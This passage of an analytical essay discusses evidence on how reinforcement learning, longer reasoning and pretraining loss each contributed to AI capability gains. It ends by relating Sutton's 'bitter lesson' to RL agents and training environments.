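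These figures have the same problem as the example with two budgets. As Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. If one gave the old model that many tokens first and trained it afterwards, the extra tokens would probably account for much less of the gain and the training for much more. The table is good evidence that the gains depend on long reasoning, but it doesn't show that training contributed little.

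Ord estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. In November 2025, Ord expected cheap increases in reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which progress would come mainly from longer and more expensive answers.

This extrapolation holds the algorithm and the base model fixed. ScaleRL reached a higher ceiling with a larger model, a larger batch or longer answers, so a laboratory can do more than extend the same curve. The slopes also come from a few of OpenAI's charts, most of them for one maths competition.

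Others dispute what longer reasoning costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that the cost per use can be high at first, but points out that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly, partly because companies train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a model uses more tokens on a longer task just as a person would take more hours, and argues that its cost should be measured as a fraction of what a person would charge. Redwood Research suspects that during 2025 new models mostly did better at the same low fraction, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

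### What pretraining loss leaves out

Newer data let us examine pretraining separately. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's base models predict a fixed set of unseen text. The measure is *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. It does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains.

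*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time must therefore have come after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on its index. At that pace, a 22-point gain, the difference between GPT-4o and o3, would take nearly four years.

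This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning mattered, at least in combination with longer reasoning, but it doesn't separate their effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of each other.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. The data are sparse, and others attribute the late-2025 change to AI systems helping with research.

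Pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a speedup of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

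A plot of loss against release dates can't show whether algorithms, data or computation caused the change. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and spare computing power at once. In that case the loss would fall unusually fast for a while without any change in the pace of research. Mowshowitz mentions two possible flaws in the data (a change in how the models divide text into tokens, and the small test set) but doubts that they explain the break.

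Another puzzle is that two broad indices of ability, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no matching break. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If so, a model could improve on benchmarks while its loss stays the same, or its loss could improve while its benchmark scores stay the same. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the years before 2026, when the loss hardly changed and scores rose quickly.

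### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that can use ever more computation, especially search and learning, eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge of the problem, even though that knowledge usually helps at first.

AlphaZero overtook a chess program that people had refined for years. Similarly, studies of data filtering found that careful selection by researchers stops improving results as training compute grows.

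Sutton's lesson is compatible with the idea that small changes to algorithms drive progress. Evidence from games and simulated robots shows that computation alone is not enough. Widening BBF's network further made the agent worse, and extra layers did not improve standard SAC, but SimbaV2's changes to SAC let it keep improving as its critic grew. These changes let a general method use more computation, as Sutton recommends, without building in knowledge of how a robot should walk.

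The lesson counts against a different kind of small change, such as the fixed task list researchers wrote for Dreamer 4 in Minecraft. Such a list helps now, but a stronger agent should be able to work out that it needs wood before diamonds.

Training environments are a harder case because their builders put in a lot of knowledge about which tasks matter and what counts as success, though not about how to succeed. Computation has replaced only part of that work so far. Even the Qwen Team's simulator first had to be trained on recordings of real environments.
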